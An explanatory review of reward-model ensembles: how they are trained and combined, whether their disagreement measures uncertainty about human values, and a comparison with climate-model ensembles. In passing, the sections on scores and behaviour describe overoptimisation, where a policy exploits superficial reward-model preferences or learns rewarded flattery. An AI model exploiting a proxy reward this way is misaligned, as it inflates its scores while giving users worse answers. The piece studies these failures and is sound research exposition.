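# Does disagreement among reward models reflect real uncertainty about values?

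## How reward models are trained, combined and compared

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of an AI system's outputs. For example, it might take a question and an answer and return a number. Developers train it on judgements from people or, increasingly, other AI systems, and then use its scores to train the AI system itself. They need a reward model because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a considerate reply, and because people cannot review every output from a training run.

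Any reward model will be wrong about some outputs. A popular way to find them is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. The AI system goes ahead when the scores are close, and otherwise asks a human or picks something safer. Whether the spread of scores is reliable enough for this use is an open question. Climate scientists have long argued over a similar one, whether the spread of climate models' projections can be used to estimate the probability of future climates.

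### Fitting scores to choices

People find it easier to choose between two responses than to write a good one themselves, as Gleave and Irving (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Reward models are therefore usually trained on a large set of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a mark for the better one. Gleave and Irving used about 93,000 training comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and they estimate that making 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work.

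The developer then takes a pretrained language model, strips off the final layer, which predicts the next word, and puts in its place a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. What training still needs is a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

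Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the next training step raises B's score and lowers A's.

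The formula allows for inconsistent choices, which are common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical rate of agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, and the paper's own reward models predicted held-out choices with about the same accuracy.

### From scores to behaviour

The AI system that the reward model scores is called the policy. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

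Best-of-n sampling optimizes more strongly against the reward model as n grows. Researchers measure the strength of this optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is how far the distribution of selected responses lies from that of ordinary ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is about 1.8 for 16 draws per prompt and only 8.4 for 12,500, the largest number Coste and colleagues used. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the divergence.

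Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely in the first place. Its usual objective has two terms:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the model before this stage of training, and the KL penalty penalises the new policy for moving away from it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 148 when β is 0.2. With a small β, the policy therefore almost always chooses the higher-scoring response, even when the difference in score is modest or mistaken.

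Developers keep the KL penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for true quality. Coste and colleagues describe overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising as optimisation continues, while true quality usually rises for a time and then falls. The penalty limits this by keeping the policy close to its starting point. But, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*, it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and it also holds the policy back where moving further away would be a real improvement. Researchers therefore want a signal that shows where the scores are reliable.

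### The scorers in use in 2026

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes combining three sources of reward. Fixed rules check whatever a rule can express. Single-number reward models, the kind discussed above, give steady scores efficiently, but a policy can more easily learn to exploit their superficial preferences. Generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation, are harder to exploit in this way, but their scores vary more.

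*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks whose answers are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced single-number reward models with a generative reward model that uses rubrics. The policy network also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering.

A rubric is a written list of criteria. One criterion might be that a medical answer should mention when to see a doctor. Shan and Shao's (2026) *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* gives the general form of the score as a weighted sum with one term for each criterion, but often the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating.

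The choice of judge matters a good deal even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model under five judges with identical rubrics. Its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge, compared with 0.257 before training. A language model with a rubric is therefore still a fallible scorer, and the question of what disagreement between scorers means still applies. DeepSeek's arrangement adds a difficulty because the same network writes the answers and scores them, so any second score has to come from elsewhere.

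### Building an ensemble

Many settings of a reward model's parameters fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well but give different scores to new outputs. A developer who trains only one model gets one of these settings and can't see how the others would score the same outputs, which is the reason to train an ensemble. Methods for building an ensemble differ mainly in how much its members have in common.

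Ensembles need the least compute when all members share one frozen language model. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, covers the main variants. One adds several small scoring networks on top of the shared model. Another gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights that modifies the large network from within. A third, dropout, uses a single network, switches off a different random part of it at each pass, and treats the repeated passes as members.

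Coste and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole network five times from the same pretrained starting point. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. Gleave and Irving varied the data too. For each ensemble member, they randomly gave each comparison either double weight or none, with equal probability, so each member learned from a different half of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues decided against resampling because less data makes each member worse.

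All of these members still descend from one pretrained model. To vary the pretraining too, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. The versions at each size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members share a pretraining run with ensembles whose members do not.

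Members can also come from different model families. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. On the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Someone who had only Gemma could not have found that difference by reshuffling the comparisons. Liu and colleagues followed the same logic when they paired judges from different vendors, with different sizes and training data.

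### Measuring disagreement

Disagreement on an output is usually the variance or standard deviation of the members' scores. If five members score one response 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and another −0.8, −0.5, 1.2, 2.1 and 3.0, both responses average 1.0, but the standard deviation is 0.16 for the first and 1.6 for the second. A system that used only the average would miss this difference. For judges that give ratings on a fixed scale, Liu and colleagues divide the gap between the highest and lowest ratings by the scale's full range, so ratings of 5 and 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 give a disagreement of 0.5.

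Ensembles commonly have five members, which is a small number for measuring disagreement. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, even when the members are independent draws from a bell curve. By the same formula, √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 members. Some of the apparent differences in disagreement between outputs are therefore due to chance.

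There is a more elementary trap. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add 5 to the score of every response to that prompt and each predicted choice stays exactly as it was, so the training data cannot settle the constant. With a single reward model this is harmless: best-of-n picks the same response, and the constant drops out of the reinforcement-learning solution too. In an ensemble it does damage. Here are three members' scores for three responses to one prompt:

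| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | −3 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| C | −2 | 3 | −7 | 5 |

All three members rank A over B over C and imply the same 88% chance that a person prefers A to B. Their raw scores differ widely only because each member has a different average for the prompt (0, 5 and −5). Centring the scores, by subtracting each member's average from its scores, turns every column into 2, 0, −2 and reduces the spread to zero.

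If the third member really reverses the order, with centred scores of −2, 0 and 2, the standard deviation is 2.3 for A and C, less than half the spurious figure, and still zero for B. A system that asked a human whenever the uncentred spread passed some threshold would ask about prompts where the arbitrary constants happened to be far apart, and could miss this one, where the members really disagree. Using the ensemble's lowest or median score is no better, because which member's score is used depends on the constants.

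Eisenstein and colleagues address the problem during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* includes the same term and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Gleave and Irving instead take the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities that one summary beats another, because the constant cancels out of those probabilities.

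Members with the same ranking can still differ after centring, and they should. A member with scores of 4, 0 and −4 ranks the responses as before, but its scores imply a 98% chance that A beats B, which is a real difference in how much better it rates A.

### The parallel with climate models

Climate science has the best-known ensembles of this kind. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), part of the World Climate Research Programme, sets common experiments for the world's climate models, such as a given path of greenhouse-gas emissions, and collects the results in a public archive. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, credit it with a central role in every report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its sixth phase has 132 registered models, 48 institutions in 26 countries and 322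 experiments. The projections of future scenarios used fewer models, 32 to 38 depending on the scenario, according to the German climate computing centre DKRZ. It is easy to read such a set of projections as a probability distribution. If 27 of 36 models projected more than two degrees of warming, for example, a reader might take the probability to be 75%. That reading gives each model an equal weight, for which *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds no compelling foundation. The field's vocabulary still encourages it. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) labels the variance between models "model uncertainty", and *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* itself says that the range of forecasts "indicates current uncertainty about the climate system".

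### The inference in five premises

Hahami and colleagues formalize the corresponding idea for reward models. They treat the reward of an output as a random quantity and the ensemble members' scores as a sample from its distribution. They add that the variance of these scores is useful only if it tracks the ensemble's actual epistemic uncertainty. Moving from disagreement to uncertainty about values, and then to a decision, requires five premises.

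1. The models estimate the values that people care about. A score has to be an estimate of how good the output is, and not of something that merely went along with goodness in the training comparisons, such as length.

2. The members represent the reward functions that the evidence leaves open. There is plenty left open. The 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet on two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time. The ensemble has to cover such possibilities in rough proportion to their plausibility.

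3. The members err separately enough for each to add information. Five copies of one model always agree, and they carry the information of one.

4. Where all members agree, they are right. Separate errors would help here: if each of five members were wrong on a fifth of outputs, independently of the others, all five would be wrong together on about one output in 3,000. If they always erred together, it would be one in five.

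5. All this stays true of the outputs that an optimiser selects. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning do not hand the ensemble typical responses. They search for high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the members overrate it.

The practical conclusion is that a system should ask a human or hold back when reward models disagree strongly, and proceed when they largely agree. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time or withholds a good answer, but proceeding when the models agree but are wrong lets a bad output through without warning. The rule for proceeding also depends more on the last two premises.

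## What there is to be uncertain about when the subject is values

The first premise was that reward models estimate the values people care about. There are at least five kinds of uncertainty about values, and collecting more of the usual data removes only one of them.

Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness of the process that produces the data, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about that process. Someone who has tossed a coin ten times doesn't know whether it is fair. After a million tosses they know, but they still can't predict the next one. Researchers who use ensembles usually estimate epistemic uncertainty from the spread between members' predictions, and aleatoric uncertainty from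 the randomness that the members themselves predict.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the developer records. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If a reward model receives only a prompt and a response, differences between raters are treated as randomness, but some of them become predictable once the data identify the rater. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that these two concepts are too few for all the uses researchers make of them. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables, categories and class of model are adequate, and this doubt is a large part of the problem when the subject is values.

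### Five kinds of uncertainty

Estimation uncertainty is uncertainty about one person's stable preferences that would go away if we observed more of that person's choices. If Ana has compared only three pairs of summaries, many scoring rules fit her choices, including some that favour brevity and others that favour detail. Each further comparison rules out some of these rules. The reward models in an ensemble trained on her choices may disagree widely at first, but they converge as the data grow, at least on outputs that resemble the training examples.

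Ana's choices also contain noise, because she may judge the same answer differently on Monday and on Friday. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this kind of inconsistency in PRISM, a public dataset of rated chatbot conversations. In a fifth of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, the same annotator had given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator met the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. With enough data, the members of an ensemble converge on how often Ana chooses each way, so their disagreement disappears even though her next choice is as unpredictable as before.

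People also differ in what they prefer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of chatbot answers. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements they sampled, respectively. Other causes were ambiguous prompts, formatting, and whether the chatbot should have refused. More data won't change whether someone prefers short or long answers, but an ensemble trained on everyone's pooled choices still converges on the share of people who choose each answer.

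A fourth possibility is that the model misspecifies how choices relate to values. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people are more likely to choose what is better according to their own values. They may instead overlook an error, enjoy flattery, or be unable to judge the computer code they are shown. Errors such as invented facts contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and Zhang and colleagues remark that annotators can find errors hard to detect. An error that every annotator misses causes no disagreement. If raters reward flattery, more comparisons train every member of an ensemble to reward it more precisely, so the spread shrinks without the mistake being corrected. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) explains that this happens because the members of an ensemble normally belong to one class of models,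 so their spread leaves out the possibility that the class is wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate a related failure on a simple curve. They trained an ensemble on data that had almost no noise on the left, where the true curve was hard to learn. All the members missed the curve there in much the same way, so the spread between them stayed low. Their estimates of the noise were too high because they included the members' own error. A reward model with the same fault would make a misjudged answer look like one that people disagree about.

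Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or good, and a person can have it even when they know all the facts and everyone's preferences. They might know exactly how caged hens live and what shoppers choose, and still not know how much a hen's suffering matters. With more comparisons, the reward models in an ensemble converge on the raters' opinion about this, whether or not that opinion is right.

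On one view, some of these questions have no settled answer, so there is no true score for the reward models to approach. The models still converge, but on whatever the raters happened to choose under the wording they were given. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related psychological argument, that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then build one from whatever comes to mind. One annotator gave the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such inconsistency doesn't prove that a question has no answer, but it does mean that a precise score can be based on a preference the annotator never had.

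### When 60% prefer A

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a reward model gives A a probability q of winning. Its average training penalty is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.673 at q = 0.6 and 0.696 at q = 0.7. The minimum is exactly at q = 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and each member of an ensemble is trained on the choices of its own random sample of n raters. The standard deviation of the members' predictions is then about √(0.24/n), which is 10 percentage points with 25 raters, one point with 2,500 and a tenth of a point with 250,000. As n grows, every member's prediction approaches 0.6 and the disagreement approaches zero, even though 40% of people still prefer B.

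The division among raters disappears from the system's behaviour too. Best-of-n always returns A when choosing between A and B. If a policy starts out giving the two answers equally often, reinforcement learning with β = 0.2 raises A's share to 88%. Many developers remove the division even earlier, by replacing the raters' votes with the majority's choice. Every record then lists A as better, and the ensemble members converge on near certainty.

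The figure of 0.6 is also consistent with two different populations. Everyone may lean slightly towards A but waver, picking it 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always pick A and 40% always pick B. One choice per rater gives the same data in both cases. Asking everyone twice would distinguish them, because 52% of the wavering population would repeat their first answer (0.6² + 0.4²), while everyone in the divided population would. A developer who doesn't record who chose what can't run this check, and adding ensemble members can't replace it.

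### An average that nobody holds

Averaging preferences can cause worse problems than hiding a minority. For example, a chatbot might give dietary advice to users, half of whom need to gain weight after an illness and half of whom need to lose it. Each group ranks its own plan first and the opposite plan last, below an off-topic reply, because the opposite plan would harm them. The data don't reveal either group's needs to the other group or to the reward model.

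| Reply | Rank for those who need to gain | Rank for those who need to lose | Average share of comparisons won | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to keep weight steady | 2 | 2 | 67% | 0.53 |
| High-calorie plan | 1 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| Low-calorie plan | 4 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Off-topic reply | 3 | 3 | 33% | −0.53 |

With unlimited data and every pair equally common, all members of a Bradley–Terry ensemble reach these scores, apart from the arbitrary constant. The steady plan, which keeps everybody at a weight they need to change, scores highest, and the two useful plans tie. Nobody ranks the replies this way. The steady plan may be the safest reply if the chatbot must answer without knowing who is asking, but the scores don't show that the user's goal matters, and the members agree completely.

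The learned scores in the table follow the column before them, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this holds in general. When the model's input leaves out something that affects people's choices, called hidden context, standard training ranks responses by their average share of comparisons won, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

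Standard reward-model training counts how many people prefer a response and largely ignores how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain ten, including it produces an average gain of 1.2 units, but the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Standard training does recover it when hidden context adds the same random variation to every response, but the grant example doesn't meet that condition because the information matters much more to a few users than to the rest.

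### Models that predict a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits them to the choices with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. Another version divides the range of scores into steps and predicts a probability for each. Neither measures estimation uncertainty, and the predicted range need not narrow as data accumulate.

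In a simulation, responses were numbers from 0 to 1. Above 0.8, a response was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. A response of 0.9 was therefore worth 0.9 on average, but each time it was worth either 1.8 or 0. The method correctly predicted a wide range of values above 0.8 and a narrow one below it.

The researchers then used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not give the model this information. They measured the share of variation in scores that the visible text explained. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the missing information. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25%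 of the time. Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores cut this to 20% when the predicted distribution was a bell curve and 13% when it was stepped. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. This is good evidence that a hidden conflict can be detectable, though the conflict here was between two sets of instructions, which is more clear-cut than most conflicts between people.

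Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, tried to measure both standard kinds of uncertainty at once. Their model predicts a mean and a variance for several attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness and coherence, and the variance is meant to capture how much human preferences vary. Three such models form an ensemble, whose disagreement is meant to capture the models' lack of knowledge. They used arithmetic, which language models of that size handle badly, as the unfamiliar material. The disagreement rose, as intended, but so did the predicted variance, even though people disagree little about arithmetic.

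This overlap hardly matters for filtering out unreliable scores. When Lou and colleagues used reinforcement learning without regard to uncertainty, the trained model beat its starting version in 60.2% of comparisons, and penalising answers with uncertain scores raised that figure. But a system must distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty to decide whether to look something up or ask a user which of two things they want. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports evidence of the same overlap in other tasks, where epistemic measures predict noise among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones do, and concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly.

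Zhang and colleagues tested how well these models detect real divisions between people. They measured how often a model ranked a pair of responses with strongly divided raters as more divisive than a pair on which raters agreed. For ordinary reward models, they treated closer scores for the two responses as a sign of division. These models ranked the pairs correctly 40 to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Models that predicted a distribution reached 55 to 65%, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on in any single case.

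Later work has focused on what such predictions mean. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every μ and every σ in the formula above leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of the variance. They solve this by also labelling some responses for whether each clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. With bars at 0 and 2, if 84% of judgements put a response above the low bar and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. This method improved results on four datasets with divided preferences. However, the labels came from other reward models or from language-model judges, so their errors carry over into the estimated scale.

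A bell curve also poorly represents people split into two camps, because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces it with a distribution that can have several peaks, and finds more peaks for answers on which human ratings disagree more.

Researchers can even build an ensemble whose disagreement represents divided opinion. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train members one after another, each on the errors left by earlier ones, until the weighted share of members preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. In the 60/40 case, members with 60% of the weight would rank A first and the rest would rank B first, no matter how much data was added. On four datasets, ensembles of only two to four members matched the votes better than any single model that always sides with the majority could.

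These members don't correspond to actual groups of people. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. We can't tell the two populations apart from pairwise comparisons unless we know which comparisons came from the same person. Even an accurate description of the division doesn't settle what to do about it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that training designed to respect diversity can still collapse several acceptable answers into one. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), even maximising average benefit across types of user may require information about them that datasets often lack.

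### What choices can't reveal

The obstacle so far has been pooling data from many people, but even unlimited data from one person would leave gaps in what we could infer about their values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, so that no amount of it could distinguish them.

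Noise in a rater's choices helps show how much better one option is than another. A perfectly consistent rater picks A over B every time, whether A is better by 0.1 or by 10, and so reveals only the order. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks A 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, which reveals the size of the difference. A system needs to know that size whenever it must choose between a safe, middling result and a gamble on a better one. But the inference depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people's choices are unlikely to fit it.

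The remaining ambiguity is often harmless because all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour, but it can matter when circumstances change. Suppose a system learns by watching an expert take an action that succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 5, and so does a flat reward of 5 for either outcome, so the expert's behaviour fits both equally well. In a setting where the action succeeds 90% of the time, the first reward averages 9 and the second still averages 5. Ensemble members might learn different candidates or all learn the same one, depending partly on their initialisation.

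In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that people pursue what they want reasonably well, and reach a more radical result. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, the rule that turns wishes into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). A chess player who loses may want to win and play badly, want to lose and play well, or want nothing and move out of habit. Every reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from it.

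Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The simplest explanations include that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, and that the person wants to do exactly what they do. A sensible account of the person's goals and biases is probably more complicated than either. An account in which the person has the opposite goals and consistently works against them is also almost as simple as the sensible one.

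Reward models also have a mirror image that predicts the same choices, in which every score has the opposite sign and people tend to choose the worse answer. The Bradley–Terry formula rules out this reading, but the developer chose that formula before seeing any data.

### Do ordinary assumptions settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and lapses, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. A developer can use the same assumptions to infer what raters prefer from the answers they pick: people mostly choose what they prefer, make more mistakes when the options are close, and don't systematically sabotage themselves. These assumptions are convincing for the kind of task on which most reward models are trained. Even Ghafouri and colleagues, who are strongly critical of rating data, accept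 that stable preferences probably lie behind many judgements where one answer is clearly better.

It is weaker for contested questions, where the errors don't simply cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than more consistent ones. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Treating everyone's noise as alike is therefore a substantive assumption that affects what the model learns to classify as harmful, though these results don't prove that the consistent annotators were right.

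More importantly for an ensemble, the reply supports trusting the scores, but not treating the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty. Assumptions narrow the options because every member shares them, but that also means disagreement between members can't show where the assumptions are wrong.

An ordinary ensemble can therefore capture only estimation uncertainty. Noise and differences between people can appear in predicted probabilities near 50% or in a learned variance, but disagreement between members fades as data grow unless a developer builds them to represent different opinions. Disagreement reflects misspecification only where members make different assumptions about how people choose, and moral uncertainty only if someone trains them on different moral views. The spread then depends on which views that person thought worth including. The first premise holds in a narrower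 form. Disagreement between members reflects uncertainty about what a pool of raters would choose, and this is a good guide to uncertainty about values only where the raters' choices are a good guide to value.

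## Whether the models in an ensemble are a sample of anything

The second premise was that an ensemble's members represent the reward functions consistent with the evidence, roughly in proportion to how plausible each one is. A pollster who draws a thousand names at random from the electoral roll can make a similar claim about voters. No such list exists for reward functions or climate models, so anyone who turns the spread between members into a probability needs another justification.

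### An ensemble of opportunity

CMIP takes results from any modelling centre that has the resources and interest to take part and meets its technical standards. Climate scientists call such a collection an ensemble of opportunity. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) consider that name optimistic in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. CMIP's third phase, which supplied the projections for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report, had 23 models from 16 institutions in 11 countries. Most groups submitted only their best model, according to Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*.

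The philosopher Wendy Parker calls the resulting ensemble "a collection of best guesses" (quoted in Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020, *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*). Best guesses tend to leave out the extremes. If twenty doctors each name the most likely diagnosis, none of them may mention a disease that they would all give a 5% chance. A count of their answers would then put its probability at zero.

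The spread can also depend on which groups happened to take part. In CMIP's third phase, projections for 2100 seemed less uncertain under a high-emissions scenario than under two lower ones, although uncertainty should grow with warming. Knutti and colleagues found that fewer models had run the high scenario. When they kept only the models that had run all three, the spread for the lower scenarios shrank considerably.

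Modelling centres could in principle coordinate to build a proper sample, but Parker sees two obstacles, which Jebeile and Crucifix call a double challenge. The centres would first have to specify the space of plausibly adequate models, which seems to require surveying every algorithm that today's computers could run. They would then have to decide what it means to sample that space systematically.

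Scientists avoid the first obstacle if they vary only the numerical settings of one model, but the second remains. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, give the example of ice in clouds. A programmer can describe the ice by how fast it falls or by the inverse, how long it stays in the cloud. The simulations come out identical, and neither quantity is a more neutral choice for sampling, but the choice changes the sample. Suppose both quantities run from 0.5 to 2 in some unit. A third of the draws have a speed below 1 if a scientist draws the speed evenly from that range, compared with two thirds if the scientist draws the time evenly.

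### Two statistical readings

The results might still behave like a sample even though nobody drew them. Climate models don't themselves produce probabilities, as Stephenson, Collins and colleagues point out in *Statistical problems in the probabilistic prediction of climate change*, so a statistician has to supply the link between their results and the real climate. Annan and Hargreaves (2011) describe two possible links in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*. Below, mᵢ is the result of model i, T is the truth, and e stands for random errors of typical size σ.

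Truth-centred: mᵢ = T + eᵢ

Exchangeable: mᵢ = M + eᵢ and T = M + e_T

On the truth-centred reading, the models scatter around the truth like darts around a bullseye. On the exchangeable reading, they scatter around some other point, M, and so does the truth. Someone who saw all the values without labels couldn't pick out the real one. The predictions are very different:

| Prediction | Truth-centred | Exchangeable |
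|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one member | σ | 1.41σ |
| Typical error of the average of n members | σ/√n | σ√(1 + 1/n) |
| Correlation between two members' errors | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the truth lies outside the range of 5 members | 6% | 33% |
| Chance that it lies outside the range of 19 members | about 1 in 260,000 | 10% |

The correlation of 0.5 arises because every member's error includes the same e_T. If the truth is well below M, most members are too high.

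James Annan's 2010 blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* compares what the two readings imply for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. From the same models, the 90% interval is 2.7 to 3.4°C on the truth-centred reading and 2.1 to 4.4°C on the exchangeable reading. Annan finds the narrow interval absurd. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, add that if models scattered around the truth, scientists could reach any precision by building more models and averaging them, without learning anything new about the climate.

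The evidence is also against the truth-centred reading. Knutti and colleagues averaged the models' simulations of present-day temperature and compared the averages with observations. As they added models, the error levelled off at more than half that of a single model. With 22 models, it was two to three times what it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The exchangeable reading predicts levelling off at 71% of a single model's error. Annan reports that observed temperature, rainfall and air pressure fell among the models' values roughly where another model's values would have, and that the models' spread was, if anything, slightly too wide.

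The exchangeable reading would justify counting models, and so treating agreement among 27 of 36 as a probability of about 75%. Annan explains how this reading could hold without any sampling. Modellers make different choices because they are unsure how the climate works, and if their uncertainty is about as large as their errors, the real climate will look like one more model. But the two may not match, so scientists have to check this for each generation of models. Abramowitz and colleagues also find it unclear whether the spread, on this reading, represents ignorance about the climate or the climate's own chaotic variation.

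### Possibilities without probabilities

Stainforth and colleagues see no reason to expect the distribution of models' results to match the probability of what will happen. Nobody has observed a climate with twice the carbon dioxide, so scientists can't check the match for the conditions they want to predict. They also don't think it helps to give better models more weight. If one model misses the observations by five standard errors and another by seven, it is more sensible to conclude that neither is realistic than to give the first more weight.

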